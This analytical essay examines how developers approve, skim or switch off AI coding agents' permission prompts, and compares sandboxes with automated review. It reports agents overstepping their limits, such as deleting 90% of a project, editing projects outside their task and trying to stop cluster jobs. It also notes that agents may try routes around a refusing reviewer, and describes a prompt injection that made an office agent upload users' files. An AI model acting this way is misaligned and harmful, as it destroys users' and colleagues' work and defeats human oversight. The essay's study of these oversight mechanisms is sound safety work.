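These thresholds are probably too high. The weekly costs behind them include the time spent setting up 2FA, as if workers repeated it every week. Counting setup once a year lowers the threshold from 1.5% to about 0.6% for someone with $741 who logs in weekly, and from 4.9% to about 3.8% for someone who logs in daily. Including the time and distress of recovering from a hack would lower the thresholds further. A worker with $52 who logs in every day should still decline, while someone with several thousand dollars in an account she rarely opens should almost certainly accept.

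In the same exercise, the researchers assumed that a quarter of workers had weak passwords and a 20% yearly risk, and that the rest had a 1% risk. Requiring 2FA of everyone would then produce a net loss of $126 a week per 1,000 workers, while using it only where the benefits exceeded the costs would produce a gain of $96. Counting the setup only once reduces the loss to about $64. Redmiles and colleagues acknowledge that the assumed risks are arbitrary, so the direction of the result matters more than the amounts.

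None of this applies to an employee who handles other people's data. Any argument that it is rational to reject measures like the recipient check has to account for customers' losses, which no study of employees described so far has measured.

The claim that people weigh costs and benefits is only roughly true. They notice effort, learn from it, and will adopt a measure that saves them effort. They respond less reliably to the size of the risk, even when a website states it as a percentage. A company that wants more of its staff to use 2FA can therefore expect to persuade more of them by cutting the number of logins than by publishing the odds of a hack.

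## How attention fails when AI agents ask for approval

A developer who answers approval prompts all day notices every interruption but may go months without seeing a dangerous request. If people learn about effort from experience but learn hardly anything about risk, he will conclude that prompts are tiresome and harmless. The predicted result is approval fatigue, in which people who have received many prompts, nearly all of them harmless, approve new ones with little attention.

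Habituation and a spent compliance budget could both lead users to approve an agent's commands without reading them. Neither would appear in the log, because a user who reads a command before approving it presses the same key as one who doesn't. To tell these users apart, a researcher has to insert a request that an attentive person would refuse.

### What repetition does to a warning

Browser warnings raised the same problem earlier. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how users responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and phishing, which were almost never false, but 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings, the kind that Herley had dismissed as nearly all false alarms. Of the users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% had decided within 1.5 seconds.

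Users clicked through 33% of certificate warnings in Firefox, a lower rate than in Chrome, and repetition may explain part of the difference. Firefox saved an exception for the site by default, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt suggest that the repeated warnings could have reduced Chrome users' attention, but they also point out that the repeats distort the click-through rates. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times clicks through 90% of the warnings in Chrome and 50% in Firefox, despite behaving the same way in both.

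An experiment can separate repetition from these other differences. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked students to install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and made them pass a quiz on the rule. More than a third of the warnings contained one of the four.

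At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw warnings with changing colours, symbols and animation rejected 76%. The students saw about 70 warnings in total, or fewer than five per weekday on average, whereas a coding agent can produce 70 prompts in an afternoon.

People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings*, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 600 online workers sorted pictures of Batman and had to dismiss a notice about their performance after each one. Each worker then received a single security warning, either after the first picture or after the fifteenth. Workers who had dismissed 14 notices paid less attention to the warning and heeded it less, and the effect was larger when the warning resembled the notices.

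A coding agent typically shows every approval request in the same dialog box, so a request to delete a database looks like the request to run the tests, which the user has already clicked through forty times.

### One dangerous command in a working session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on this situation. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

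The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Automated review blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that automated review blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
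| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the dangerous commands that automated review missed. They refused only 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that automated review blocked. Using human and automated review together would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than automated review alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to those of automated review, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Perhaps those commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

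A high catch rate means little by itself, since a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the rate at which automated review blocked harmless commands in this experiment. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, that rate was 0.4%, so the model was probably not blocking commands indiscriminately. In a harder test reported in the same article, automated review missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The commands in the tester experiment were clearly dangerous by design, and subtler ones might be harder for both people and models to catch.

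The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Automated review performed as well late in a session as it did early on.

This matches the prediction, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the vendor didn't choose at random, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who were clicking quickly all along.

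The decline also explains only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had stayed as alert as they were early in the session, they would still have approved 83% of the dangerous commands.

### Whether real developers would do better

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and it published the result to justify making automated review the default. The announcement omits the dangerous commands and the testers' instructions about approving them. With 1,053 people, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, so the study's design is a bigger concern than its sample size.

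The most serious of these doubts is that the testers would have lost none of their own work if the agent had wiped the test environment, so the harm in Herley's inequality was close to zero for them. They could have read every command and still reasonably decided that it wasn't their problem. A developer with unsaved work on the machine has a much better reason to refuse.

But that developer has probably also answered thousands of prompts, almost all harmless, and has a deadline. The experiment can't show whether the first fact or the second matters more. I expect real developers to catch more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session, but the announcement gives no figure for this.

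The announcement includes some evidence from real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. So developers let serious mistakes through even when they have something at stake. The gap between the two percentages is harder to interpret, because users chose their own settings and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. The percentages also leave out the dangerous actions people refused, so they can't show what share of dangerous actions people caught.

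### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many of them may well click by reflex, as Anthropic infers from this rate, but the rate is poor evidence for it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 of them are dangerous. The table compares three users who all approve every harmless request.

| User | Dangerous requests approved | Overall approval rate |
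|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and catches every danger | 0 of 5 | 99.5% |
| Catches danger as often as the testers did | About 4.3 of 5 | 99.9% |
| Never looks | 5 of 5 | 100% |

The approval rates of the ideal reviewer and the user who never looks differ by half a percentage point. Both approve more often than the real users, who refuse 30 requests in every 1,000. If only roughly 5 in 1,000 requests are dangerous, most of those refusals must have other causes, such as an agent working on the wrong file.

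Anthropic's earlier article put the approval rate at 93%. Refusals have therefore fallen from 7% to 3%, which could mean that users have become less attentive, that agents make fewer silly requests, or that users' allow rules have changed which requests reach them. The approval rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

Claude Code can present a plan for the user's approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they clearly don't approve everything the agent shows them. But the difference doesn't establish that 3% is too low. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, and rejecting one is often just a way of asking for changes, while a test command that needs no changes should be approved every time.

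The important measure is how often people approve actions they should refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured this in people without a software background. Participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email and travel. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. Seven of these were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

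Yan's participants refused 59.6% of the overreaching requests, more than four times the testers' rate, while approving about 73% of all requests. They may have looked harder because there was more to find, but they also read plain descriptions of each action instead of commands, answered only 18 prompts, and did a different job.

A second group in the same study casts some doubt on that explanation. For these 44 people, a model let 8 harmless actions through without asking, so they answered only 10 prompts, 7 of which were for overreaching actions. They refused 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the first group. Seeing fewer prompts, with a higher share that deserved refusal, didn't make people more careful, at least over such a short session.

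Users probably thought about some of their approvals. In the group that saw all 18 prompts, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which seems helpful though nobody had asked for it. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. People clicking without reading would have approved both about equally often.

### What developers say they do

Two independent studies from late 2026 asked developers about their habits. One of them, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. It asked how carefully they reviewed the code an agent wrote, and how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review.

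Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully apparently aren't more careful with commands, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without changing the code.

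The 61% includes developers who were lax about only one of the seven types of action, so it sounds worse than it is. For any one type, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% (reading passwords and other sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected services). Many of these approvals may also be sensible, since Wu and colleagues say that a familiar, low-risk action doesn't need close review.

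Developers don't seem to approve agents' actions carelessly because they are unaware of the danger. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may lead to incidents, which people then know about, or some other habit may lead to both. Either explanation is more likely than that hearing about incidents makes people careless. More than half of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, and some may rely on that instead of the prompts.

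For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them, and 21% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Most of them (77%) also said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to ration attention, but someone who skims has to notice that a request is risky before deciding to read it properly, and the dangerous prompt in Anthropic's experiment looked like any other.

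Both studies rely on self-reports, but a person who has stopped noticing prompts is badly placed to report it, and Salerno and colleagues think their figure for declining care is probably too low. Respondents were also volunteers with an interest in agents. Wu and colleagues had to discard almost two-thirds of their 583 submissions as incomplete, careless, duplicated or otherwise suspect, which suggests that surveying developers online has become hard. Neither study recorded what people approved. They support Anthropic's experiment on the general point that many people approve without reading, but they can't confirm that people miss 86% of clear dangers.

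### Telling habituation from a spent budget

The phone app experiment is good evidence for habituation itself. Changing a warning's colours doesn't make it easier to obey, since the student still has to give up the app and find another, so the 21-point difference between the groups at the end must come mainly from attention. The smaller decline among students who saw changing designs, from 87% to 76%, could come from reduced attention or from the trouble of obeying.

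In the Batman experiment, the researchers replaced the security warning with a picture of a yellow duck for some workers. Workers who were merely tired should have reacted slowly to both the duck and the warning. The researchers conclude from this comparison that the notices, rather than fatigue, had dulled people's response to things that looked like notices.

Nobody ran such a check in the studies of AI agents, and most of their results fit either explanation. The fall from 17% to 5% over a session could have happened because testers stopped noticing the prompts or because they got fed up with reading them. In a laboratory part of the app study, people's attention to warnings partly recovered overnight, but this doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because a daily compliance budget would also refill by morning.

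The difference in how carefully developers read plans and prompts is just as ambiguous. A bad plan wastes developers' time, so reading it is part of their primary task and need not draw on their compliance budget. Plans are also less frequent and more varied than prompts, so developers have less chance to become habituated to them. Both explanations also fit developers who study an agent's code but approve its commands with little scrutiny.

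The interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* come closest to showing a used-up compliance budget, because participants knew what the prompts were for and gave reasons for deciding that they took too much effort. One found that reading and approving each request "really is exhausting". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something, which fits Kirlappos's finding that people put up with less under a deadline.

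Others described habituation. One worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". The same person also said there were too many requests to go through, so one developer can evidently experience both habituation and overload. Eighteen interviews can't show which is more common.

Anthropic could fairly easily extend its experiment to distinguish lost patience from habituation. It could ask each tester, right after the approval, what the command would have done. Testers who had lost patience could often answer, while habituated testers would have little idea. Anthropic could also test for a shared compliance budget by giving half the testers a tedious security task beforehand, such as setting up a new password and a second login step, and seeing whether they caught fewer dangerous commands than the others.

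A developer might also skip reading prompts because it isn't worth his time, even if he has plenty of compliance budget left. Suppose he answers 100 prompts on each of 250 working days, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading one properly takes ten seconds. Reading them all would take about 69 hours a year. If he then caught all 25 dangerous commands, instead of the 13.6% that the testers caught, he would avoid about 22 more accidents and spend just over three hours reading for each one avoided.

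Whether reading every command is worth the time depends on how long the accident it prevents would take to repair. A few overwritten files in a project with saved versions take minutes to restore, while a deleted customer database could take weeks, much of it other people's time. If only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, each avoided accident takes about 32 hours of reading, and skimming starts to look reasonable to the developer. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

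Reading an approval prompt carefully may not reveal the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. These prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Even a developer with his whole compliance budget left won't know what he is approving unless he opens the script.

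## When people switch off or widen an agent's restrictions

A developer who is tired of approval prompts can stop them from appearing instead of continuing to approve them unread. Anthropic's documentation shows that when Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, the choices include "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again". Both take about the same effort. He can also write a broader allow rule by hand, or start the agent in bypass mode.

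### What the two ideas predict

Both the compliance budget and Herley's inequality predict that people will loosen a restriction that keeps delaying their work, and will do so broadly. Suppose an agent sends 100 permission prompts a day, five for each of 20 kinds of command, and an allow rule takes a minute to write however broad it is. A rule for one kind of command saves five prompts a day, while a rule for all of them saves 100. The broad rule also lets more accidents through, but if accidents are rare, or if colleagues would bear most of the loss, the added risk hardly affects the developer's own calculation.

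Once the task is done, a user who has loosened a restriction has little reason to tighten it again. Tightening it takes effort, brings back the permission prompts, and only protects against an accident the user has probably never seen. The user may also forget about the missing restriction, since it doesn't interrupt anyone.

Developers will probably respond differently to a block, because patience won't get the task done. If the agent can't reach a file it needs, the developer can loosen the restriction, do that step himself, use another tool or give up. A narrow exception would be enough, but first he has to work out which restriction is responsible. Switching off all the restrictions usually works whatever the cause, which is attractive to someone with a deadline.

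As with the insurance employee's recipient check, timing helps to distinguish an exhausted compliance budget from rational rejection. If people loosen restrictions because their budget has run out, it should happen after many prompts or other security demands, but if they think prompts aren't worth answering, it should happen on a quiet morning too.

### Broad rules and lasting settings

Anthropic published usage figures from mid-2026, when Claude Code still asked permission before running most commands by default. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually written an allow rule for shell commands. Some of these rules were very broad: 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much.

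Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with a rule had written one that permits nearly anything. If they are shares of the rule writers, about half of them had, which is 24% of all users. Either way, broad rules are common, as both ideas predict.

Impatience may not be the only reason developers let an agent run any Python script. A rule without a wildcard matches one exact command, so allowing one script doesn't cover the next one the agent writes. Developers can't list scripts that don't exist yet, and some who allowed all of Python may have wanted a narrower rule that would still work. Anthropic's engineers say that many users set up blanket rules for convenience, which is consistent with impatience but doesn't rule out the lack of a workable narrower rule.

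The figures also show that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is weaker evidence that users loosen restrictions broadly, because it counts someone who once silenced the prompt for a test command together with someone who never sees a prompt. Clicking "don't ask again" saves a rule that covers only what the prompt named.

Users started 25% of interactive sessions in bypass mode, having turned off the prompts in advance with a launch option or a stored default. Some may have decided that prompts aren't worth answering, and one developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* did sometimes go straight to bypassing them. Others may have lost patience once, changed the default, and never changed it back. The session count can't distinguish between these explanations.

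The 25% figure also doesn't show how many of the sessions ran inside isolated machines or containers, where Anthropic recommends bypass mode. Heavy users start more sessions, so the share of people who work this way may be lower. Some direct testimony about motive comes from Gusto, a payroll software company. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted automated review because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. This is a customer's story in a product announcement, but it closely matches the predicted behaviour.

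Claude Code's design helps to explain why loosened settings last. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user clicks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves the rule for all future sessions in that code repository. The equivalent approval for file edits ends with the session. Anthropic says that the share of users with permanent rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. This could happen without users becoming less patient, as long as few of them delete old rules.

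Some of these settings remain after the change to automated review. While automated review is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest allow rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Users who had already chosen a different default generally kept it. Claude Code asks some of them once whether they want to change, and those who decline keep the old setting.

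Many developers may have a usual level of freedom they give agents, rather than loosening restrictions only for the task at hand. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities. 53% of developers gave high autonomy for testing, the most for any activity, and 34% did for planning, the least. But differences between activities explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 28%. This evidence is suggestive at best, because some of the remaining 70% could come from developers adjusting to the task in their own ways.

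Yan's experiment seems to contradict the prediction that people loosen restrictions broadly. A third group, of 35 participants, set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 told the assistant to ask, 16 told it never to act, and only 10 let it act freely. But they set these rules before the assistant had interrupted them, and they later approved 67% of the prompts for overreaching actions. The study took about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether participants would have changed their rules from "ask" to "allow" after a week of prompts.

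Some developers resist loosening an agent's restrictions. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 22% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept credentials or sensitive code off-limits. Others learned only afterwards what broad access allowed. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace to change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too.

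### When a restriction blocks the task

Allow rules and bypass mode mostly remove prompts that the user could have answered, so the usage figures mainly measure friction. The best evidence about blocks comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which examined 290 public reports of file problems involving 13 agents, collected from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of the reports came from bug trackers. In 158 cases, an agent had done confirmed harm. The rest described attacks that someone had demonstrated, or flaws that hadn't yet been shown to hurt anyone.

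In 41 of the reports, the sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes stopped agents from running test suites, building projects or using the computer's graphics processor. Many agents then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox, so the block becomes an extra step for the user. The researchers say that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether.

One case follows the whole predicted sequence. A user of the coding tool Cursor wanted the agent to clean up duplicate files, but deletion protection blocked it, so he turned the protection off. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. He could have deleted the duplicates himself or turned the protection back on afterwards, but both would have taken effort he had used an agent to avoid.

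User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without approval, which the researchers attribute to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise involve. These reports show how switching off prompts can lead to damage, but we would need to compare how often things go wrong with and without prompts to know whether it makes damage more likely.

The 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that automatic approval adds almost no risk, because the reports cover many agents over two years and people seldom post about a file they restored in a minute. The researchers also found errors by the AI model in 168 reports and failures of the agent software's own protections in 218, so at least a third of the reports had more than one cause. Better review might have prevented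 some of the damage even where poor review wasn't the main problem.

Users can also get past a block without changing the agent's settings, by doing the task themselves. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* preferred to delete files himself when deletion was justified, and another would probably make changes to system settings himself. Anthropic's analysis of how people use its agents, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that 7% of user interruptions of Claude Code happened because users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the software. These users cannot all have been avoiding a restriction.

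This workaround may be safer than the employees' workarounds described earlier, because a person who deletes a folder himself has at least chosen the folder. But if he pastes in a command that the agent wrote, he bypasses the agent's restrictions, and the only check left is his own reading of the command.

The agent may also lack access that the user has. Of the times Claude Code stopped work on its own, 12% were to request missing credentials, tokens or access. The user can unblock it by sharing their own, much as employees lent a new colleague a login. The analysis doesn't record how often people did that, and none of these studies counted how many blocked users loosened a restriction, did the step by hand or gave up. The prediction about blocks is therefore supported by individual cases, whereas the prediction about friction is supported by usage data.

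### Watching instead of approving

People who switch off approval prompts may be supervising the agent in another way. Anthropic's analysis found that new Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users.

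Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. If so, bypass mode can be part of a kind of shadow security, in which users watch the agent instead of answering its prompts. The Decoder, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, was more sceptical, concluding from the same study that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the intervention rate nearly doubled with experience but was still only 9% of turns.

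The figures are averages for users at each level of experience, so they don't show that the people who approved actions automatically were the ones who watched the agent. The extra interruptions could have come in sessions with manual approval. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default of manual approval at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. Inside the company, interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December as the agent improved.

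Surveys give mixed support to the idea that users watch agents instead of approving their actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and may do each at different times. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it with other protections. None of the 110 links they tested between autonomy in an activity and use of a safeguard was statistically significant. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions less carefully when the agent did ask.

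The problems people watch for may matter more than how often they interrupt. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons didn't include preventing damage. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

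Developers need to correct an agent that misunderstands a task to get their own work done, so they have a reason to keep doing it even when they have no patience left for security. This also prevents some overreach, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions is more likely to change the wrong thing. Correction works less well against a single destructive command, which can finish before anyone reacts. In public reports of file damage, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, but 40% of the cases where the outcome was known involved unrecoverable losses.

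The testers who approved commands by hand caught only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, so a developer who replaces manual approval with occasionally watching the agent work may give up little safety. The loss is greater for the few who read the approval prompts.

### When answering prompts is worth the time

A rough calculation shows how much damage an accident would have to do for reviewing prompts to be worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative, except for the detection rate.

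| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per working day | 100 | Invented, though Anthropic mentions dozens or hundreds |
| Time per prompt | 5 seconds | Invented |
| Working days per year | 230 | Invented |
| Yearly chance that the agent proposes a seriously dangerous command | 10% | Invented |
| Chance that the user catches it | 13.6% | Anthropic's experiment with testers |

The prompts take 100 × 5 × 230 = 115,000 seconds, or about 32 hours a year. Reviewing them prevents an accident in 10% × 13.6% = 1.36% of years. If H is the harm from an accident in hours of work, Herley's inequality becomes

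32 < 0.0136 × H

so review pays only if an accident would cost more than about 2,350 hours, which is well over a year of one person's work. The 10% covers only commands that could do damage on something like this scale. The earlier example, with 25 dangerous commands a year, also counted small accidents such as a few overwritten files.

Changing the assumptions moves the threshold a good deal. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, review takes 51 hours a year, and an accident would have to waste about 3,760 hours to justify it. If users catch only 5% of dangerous commands, as the testers did after 50 or more prompts, the threshold at five seconds per prompt is about 6,400 hours. If they caught everything, it would be 320 hours. The calculation leaves out the time users need to return to other work after each interruption,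 which would raise all of these thresholds.

Now suppose an accident would take up 3,000 hours, 200 of the user's time and 2,800 of other people's. The table shows the average yearly result, in hours, under the original assumptions.

| | Loss in an accident | Saved by review | Spent on review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 200 | 3 | 32 | −29 |
| Other people | 2,800 | 38 | 0 | +38 |
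| Everyone together | 3,000 | 41 | 32 | +9 |

Reviewing the prompts takes the user 32 hours a year and saves him three, but it saves his colleagues another 38, so the review is worth the time for the group. If he thinks only of himself, he should switch the prompts off, but his colleagues would prefer him to keep them. The same kind of externality made it hard to call the insurance employee's choice rational for everyone.

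Making him more attentive wouldn't remove the conflict. Even if he caught every dangerous command, he would spend 32 hours a year on the prompts to avoid only 20 hours of his own losses (10% of 200). Answering the prompts would save him time overall only if they took less time or he bore more of the loss.

Experience would hardly change his mind. At a 10% yearly risk, about two-thirds of developers would go four years without seeing a seriously dangerous command, and by then each would have answered 92,000 prompts with no apparent benefit.

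### Where the comparison with passwords weakens

Herley's case against reading web addresses was strong because phishing did limited harm and banks refunded much of the loss. An agent can do much more damage at once, and a user can't count on anyone to restore what it destroys. Of the reports of file damage with a known outcome, 23% involved total data loss and another 17% partial loss. Such reports probably overrepresent bad accidents, but they show that a developer who estimates the harm from his own years without an accident could greatly underestimate it.

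The damage can also spread beyond the person who chose the settings. In those reports, 42% of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks reached outside the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that tried to stop programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Automated review, which bypass mode skips, caught the commands before they ran.

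Loosening an agent's restrictions can increase the number of risky actions as well as remove the check on them, whereas ignoring advice about phishing doesn't cause more phishing emails to arrive. An agent that doesn't have to wait for approval gets more done in a day, and its user may give it longer tasks. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1%) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. If the yearly chance of a dangerous command rises with the number of actions, a developer who estimates that chance from his time with approval prompts will underestimate the risk of working without them.

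An agent may also look for another route to its goal after a refusal, which a locked folder or a password form never does.

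## Restrictions that people will leave in place

A restriction prevents no harm once the user has switched it off. People will loosen a restriction that takes too much effort or stops the agent from doing work they want, so designers have to consider both of these as well as how much harm the restriction prevents. If it prevents almost none, the designer should withdraw it, as Herley recommended for old security advice.

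*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and reports tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Users of the commercial agents often had to choose between approving actions constantly and relying on an automated reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action its permissions covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, although the setting for that action was "Needs approval".

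Some proposed systems let people write rules in plain language or pick from a short menu, as on a phone. Others have a model predict the rules from the user's request. Michael and Roesner checked 21 systems for three properties: low effort for the user, formally precise rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. No system had all three, but five combined low effort with that kind of enforcement. A sandbox can also combine the two.

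### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what all of an agent's commands can do, so the agent can run the project's tests a hundred times without asking the user to approve each run. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the limits have to cover both files and the network, because an agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and one that could change any file could break out of the sandbox.

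Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't say which users or tasks this figure covers, and the figure doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

Still, a reduction of that size would change the earlier calculation. The developer who spent 32 hours a year answering 100 prompts a day would spend about five hours a year answering 16 a day. If every seriously dangerous command still triggered a prompt and he caught 13.6% of them, as the testers did, an accident would have to waste more than about 380 hours for reviewing prompts to save the whole group time, compared with 2,350 before. If he counted only the 200 hours he would lose himself, he would have to catch about a quarter of the dangerous commands to save as much time as he spent. With 100 prompts a day, he could not have saved that much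 even by catching them all.

That assumption is generous, because a sandboxed agent can damage the project folder without triggering a prompt. Anthropic warns that an agent with write access to a project can still modify its code, and that one with network access can leak anything it can read. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer.

Setting up the sandbox takes some work, which offsets part of the effort it saves users. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, it works on a Mac without extra software, but Linux users have to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a change to a system security policy. Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, so a developer who misses the warning may wrongly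 think he is protected.

Restricting network access takes continuing effort from users. When a command tries to reach a new site, the user can refuse, allow it once or allow it permanently. Permanent permission avoids the most prompts, but it can allow more than the user intended. Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, needed access to Anthropic's own servers, and an outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent use that access to upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic then restricted the connection to the user's own session.

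Despite these drawbacks, a sandbox may take less effort than a good set of allow rules. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says the company built a sandbox instead of "extremely granular" lists of allowed commands. Developers can usually name the folder an agent should work in more easily than they can list every command it will need.

### How automated review works

Claude Code's automated review, called auto mode, handles each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents in detail. With a few exceptions, it works like this:

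1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule lets it run.
2. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit most files in the project folder without review.
3. For other actions, the reviewing model makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning about it at length.
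5. If the model still objects, Claude Code blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that it can look for a safer way to continue.

The second look spares users many interruptions but lets more overreach through. In Anthropic's tests, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real overreach. With the second look, those figures were 0.4% and 17%. At the lower rate of mistaken blocks, an agent that took 500 actions a day would face about two, and could usually find another way to continue.

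The default rules cover actions that destroy data, leak it, weaken security or affect other people's work. Examples include deploying software to customers, overwriting the shared history of a code repository, and disabling a test that guards against a security flaw. The model checks what a command would do as well as how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model checks the script's contents.

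The model also has to determine what the user authorised. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission.

Anthropic has relaxed at least one rule in auto mode. Its article on building the feature listed pushing code directly to a repository's main branch as a blocked action, but the current documentation lists it as allowed by default. Some developers push to main every day, so the old rule probably blocked a lot of work that users wanted done.

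After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual prompts, and automated review resumes once the user approves the prompted action. In an unattended run, Claude Code refuses the action and lets the agent continue. OpenAI's Codex is stricter and stops the run after repeated refusals, because an agent might otherwise keep trying to get around the reviewer.

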